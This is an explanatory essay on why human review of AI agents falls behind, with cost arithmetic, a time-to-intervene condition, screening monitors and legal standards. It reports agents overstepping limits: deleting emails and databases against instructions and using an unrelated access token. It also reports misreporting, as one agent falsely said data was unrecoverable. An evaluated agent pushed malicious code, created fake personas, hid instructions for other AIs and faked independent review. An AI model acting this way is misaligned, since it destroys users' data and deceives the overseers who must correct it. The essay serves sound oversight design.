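If a company's agent performs 10,000 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking each day's actions takes about 833 hours. The company would need 105 reviewers working eight-hour days without breaks to keep up.

The company can respond by changing any of the numbers. The costs below assume that a reviewer is paid $40 an hour.

| Response | Result | Drawback |
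|---|---|---|
| More staff | 105 reviewers check everything at five minutes each | About $33,000 a day, or $3.33 per action |
| Faster review | One reviewer has 2.9 seconds per action, and ten have 29 seconds | Only very simple questions get a real answer |
| Smaller sample | 200 actions take about 17 hours, or roughly two reviewers | Nobody reads the other 98% |
| Fewer actions | One reviewer can check 96 actions a day, and ten can check 960 | Even with ten reviewers, the company loses 90% of the agent's output |

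A company that says it can't review everything its agents do may just be unwilling to pay for it. A lender would hardly notice a $3.33 review cost on a mortgage decision, but the same cost on each postcode correction would make it pointless to use an agent for that work.

When an agent outpaces its reviewers, companies are most likely to drift into faster review, because nobody has to decide on it. Suppose one reviewer can check 96 actions a day and the agent takes 100. The queue grows by only four a day, but after 250 working days it holds 1,000 actions, more than ten days' work. Someone will probably ask the reviewer to hurry up long before then. A growing queue is an early sign that the reviewer will soon be approving actions without properly checking them.

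The company can also combine these responses. If narrow permissions keep 9,000 of the actions from doing serious harm, it could check 100 of those at five minutes each and all of the other 1,000 at two minutes each. That takes about 42 hours a day, which six reviewers could manage. This works only if the company is right about which actions can't do serious harm.

### The time condition

A person can prevent an action's harm only if

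time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible,

counting from the moment the agent acts. For the intake agent's letter to the firm's own client, the right-hand side is a few seconds, but for the wrong deadline it may be years.

Better alerts help reviewers notice a problem sooner, and better records help them understand it faster. The time they have to undo an agent's action depends mostly on the system the agent is acting on, and deployers can often extend that time far more than they can speed up a person. For example, keeping deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days gives reviewers more extra time than staff training could save.

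Some harm builds up gradually, so even a late response can limit it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the software condensed the conversation to fit the model's working memory.

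Yue saw the deletions as they happened and told the agent to stop, but it carried on. Fortune (2026) reported that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. She understood the problem almost at once but could not act on it quickly enough. A control on her phone that cut off the agent's access would have saved some of the emails, and an account that could read mail but not delete it would have saved them all. Nannini and colleagues recommend restricting an email-summarising agent's account in this way.

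### A freeze, a token and an open internet connection

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. After nine days he told the agent to freeze the code. When he returned to the project, the agent had erased his database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

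Lemkin noticed nothing until the data was gone, and the agent then wrongly told him that he could not get it back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also covered database changes, and Replit did recover the data. Lemkin lost time because he believed the agent's account of its mistake. A supervisor should look up the recovery options from a source other than the agent, preferably before anything goes wrong. A freeze enforced by software would have prevented the deletion by removing the agent's permission to change the live database until Lemkin restored that permission.

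PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had much less time. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using a coding agent for a routine task in a test environment when the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, so it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the company's live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware.

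Crane says in an account saved on Readwise that he alerted the chief executive of Railway, his hosting company, within ten minutes. Though quick, his response was about 60 times too slow to stop the deletion. The backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it, so the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

A narrower token would have stopped the agent. Crane had created the one it used for routine work on web domains and did not know it could also delete live data. Backups stored elsewhere would have limited the loss. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its website, but not one made by a program. If that window had covered programs, Crane's ten minutes would have been enough. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted through the same command eleven days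 earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered Crane's data and extended the 48-hour window to commands from programs.

Crane also complained that the deletion had required no confirmation, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes. A confirmation step would have helped only if it went to a person, because an agent that can send a delete command can also type "DELETE" when prompted.

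The best-documented case is in *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst run, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Willison describes a diagram from the technical report that shows a 34.5-hour timeline of that run.

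AISI's staff knew nothing about this until the morning of July 28, when a general security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They found the malicious code within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They noticed the problem so late because AISI had no live monitoring of the agents. Outsiders prevented the worst outcome. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public warned that it was malware while the agent was still arguing for it.

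AISI says live monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It already restricted network access in its other evaluations, and letting these agents download tools from approved sites but not post anything would probably have been enough. The setting was unusual, and AISI does not know how far the agent realised it was dealing with real people. Still, these supervisors were specialists in dangerous AI behaviour, and they missed the agent's behaviour for up to three days.

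News reports of incidents don't show how often agents overstep, because they cover only the cases where something went wrong. SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 benchmark by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded their user's authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Across the 24 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort, task success did not correlate with staying within bounds, so deployers shouldn't assume that a more capable agent needs less supervision.

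### Slowing the agent to the pace of review

If the agent can act only as fast as someone can check its actions, full review becomes possible again, but output falls as shown in the table. This limit makes sense when each action matters a lot and few are needed, as with settlement offers.

A speed limit without a check before each action does little to prevent a single catastrophic command. The PocketOS agent did its damage with one command, which a limit of 12 actions an hour would have allowed. Speed limits are more useful when harm builds up over many actions. If Yue's agent had been able to delete only one email a minute, she would have lost five emails during a five-minute run to her computer.

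A delay can be better than a speed limit because it doesn't reduce the amount of work the agent does. Suppose a company's agent writes 1,250 emails an hour and holds each one for ten minutes before sending it. The agent still sends as many emails a day, but at any moment about 208 are waiting and a person can cancel them. The delay adds ten minutes to the right-hand side of the time condition, but it helps only if something draws a person's attention to the bad email within those ten minutes.

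The main objection to slowing agents down is that delay also does harm. A bank that waited for a person to confirm each suspected theft would let thieves empty accounts. But blocking a payment is usually easy to undo, while recovering stolen money is not, so the bank can let software block payments immediately and have a person review the blocks afterwards. By the same reasoning, an agent at the intake firm could pause a doubtful letter on its own authority, but not send one.

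### Holding only the risky branch

Making everything wait for one approval wastes time, and Nannini and colleagues worry that organisations will respond by requiring fewer approvals. They propose that software trace how the agent's planned actions depend on one another. When an action needs a person's decision, the software would hold it and everything that uses its result, while the rest continues. After the decision, the software would recheck the held actions against current conditions before running them. This check would matter if, for example, the customer paid the contractor while the demand letter was awaiting approval.

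At the intake firm, a lawyer might not review the conflict search until two hours after the agent has finished it. In the meantime, the agent could research the law and propose a deadline, but the letter would have to wait for the lawyer's review.

However, the software needs a record that the letter depends on the conflict search. Nannini and colleagues would suspend only branches with a direct data dependency on the held action. The agent writes the letter from the invoices and the law, and uses nothing from the conflict search, so software that traced only the flow of data would find no connection and could send the letter while the search was still waiting for a lawyer. Someone at the firm has to write this legal dependency into the system. Letting the other branches continue may also cause harm. Lawyers search for conflicts early partly to avoid learning the secrets of someone they may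 have to turn away, and an agent that kept reading the contractor's papers would defeat that purpose.

Holding branches saves the agent time but doesn't reduce the reviewers' work. If the software holds 500 of the 10,000 daily actions, checking them at five minutes each still takes about 42 hours, so the deployer needs a way to choose which actions to hold. Nannini and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. An agent needs human oversight if it handles untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and takes autonomous action that affects people. The intake agent does all three, since it reads emails from strangers, searches confidential client records and sends demands for payment. The rule identifies agents that need oversight, but the firm still has to decide which of their actions to hold.

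### Using AI to choose what people see

A second AI system can read every action and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose ten of the 10,000 daily actions are wrong, and the screener flags 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the others. It then flags nine wrong actions and about 200 correct ones, which take reviewers about 17 hours to check. A random sample of 200 would take nearly as long to check but contain only 0.2 wrong actions on average, so the screener shows reviewers 45 times as many errors.

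Reviewers still have to recognise the wrong actions that the screener flags. About 22 of every 23 alerts are false alarms, so reviewers come to expect that nothing is wrong. Out of ten wrong actions, the screener misses one and flags nine. If reviewers spot 60% of those nine, they stop five or six and miss three or four. Improving the screener further would therefore help less than improving what happens after an alert.

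When an agent acts quickly, a screener that can block its actions is more useful than one that can only report them. An alert would have given Crane nine seconds at most to respond, but a screener that had to approve the command before it ran could have held it until he answered. The deployer also has to decide what happens if the screener breaks down. If the agent carries on without it, the protection is lost, perhaps without anyone noticing.

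The biggest danger is that the screener and the agent make the same mistakes. Suppose four of the ten errors come from a shared misunderstanding. If the screener catches 90% of the other six but none of these four, it catches about 54% overall. Its catch rate would still be 90% in a test that used only ordinary errors. Using a model from another developer may help, but both models may have learned from much of the same text. Giving the screener different information is often more effective. A screener that reads the intake agent's log will find a completed conflict search, while one that checks the company register can find the customer's former name.

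The screener should also not rely on what the agent writes about its own work. Nannini and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents, some of which reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't. In the AISI incident, the agent hid instructions for other AI systems in a bug report. It also posted a favourable review of its code from a second fake account, then thanked that account for its "independent verification". A screener that read only the discussion might have concluded that someone had checked the code. It would have been harder to fool if it had checked what the code did or who had created the accounts.

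Someone has to supervise the screener as well. Adding a third AI system to watch it may catch more errors, but then the third system needs supervision too. In practice, a person has to sample the actions the screener passed, test it with several kinds of planted errors, and repeat both checks after any update to the agent or the screener. The person has to rely mainly on the planted errors because, as the sampling results showed, a small sample of passed actions gives little information about rare errors.

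That person should also control the screener's sensitivity. If a more cautious setting flags 5% of correct actions instead of 2%, daily alerts rise from about 209 to about 509, which take 42 hours to review. A company with two reviewers will be tempted to choose a setting that keeps their queue manageable. The size of its staff then determines how much risk it takes, without anyone having decided whether that risk is acceptable.

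AI screening is also useful after the fact. AISI's investigation covered more than 212,000 messages, according to NeuralTrust, a security company. Reading them at 30 seconds each would have taken one person about 221 eight-hour days. AISI combined automated scanning with expert analysis and published its findings about a week after the alert.

### Whether AI screening counts as supervision

No court or regulator discussed here has accepted AI screening by itself as adequate supervision of an agent. Some have accepted automation as part of supervision, but with people still involved. The SEC requires automatic checks on orders but makes a broker's chief executive certify those checks, and in *Schulte* people checked samples of the AI tool's decisions. FINRA has only noted that firms are exploring surveillance agents.

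Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit about people, but Nannini and colleagues point out that a person's ability to intervene has to be "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. They conclude that review after the fact is not enough where an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that the deployer then needs a way to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt. This is close to the time condition, but the law allows some irreversible harm if the risk is low enough. A screener could help an overseer meet this standard by picking out the actions that need a decision, but under the Act a person should still be able to make that decision.

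Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because agents are designed to work largely without people. Their criticism is fair, but the deployer is still responsible. The Spanish data protection authority says that an agent's autonomy does not remove legal responsibility for how it handles personal data, and the Dutch authority holds the deploying organisation fully accountable for the risks of highly autonomous agents. A deployer that argued no person could have kept up would also have to explain why it let the agent run that fast.
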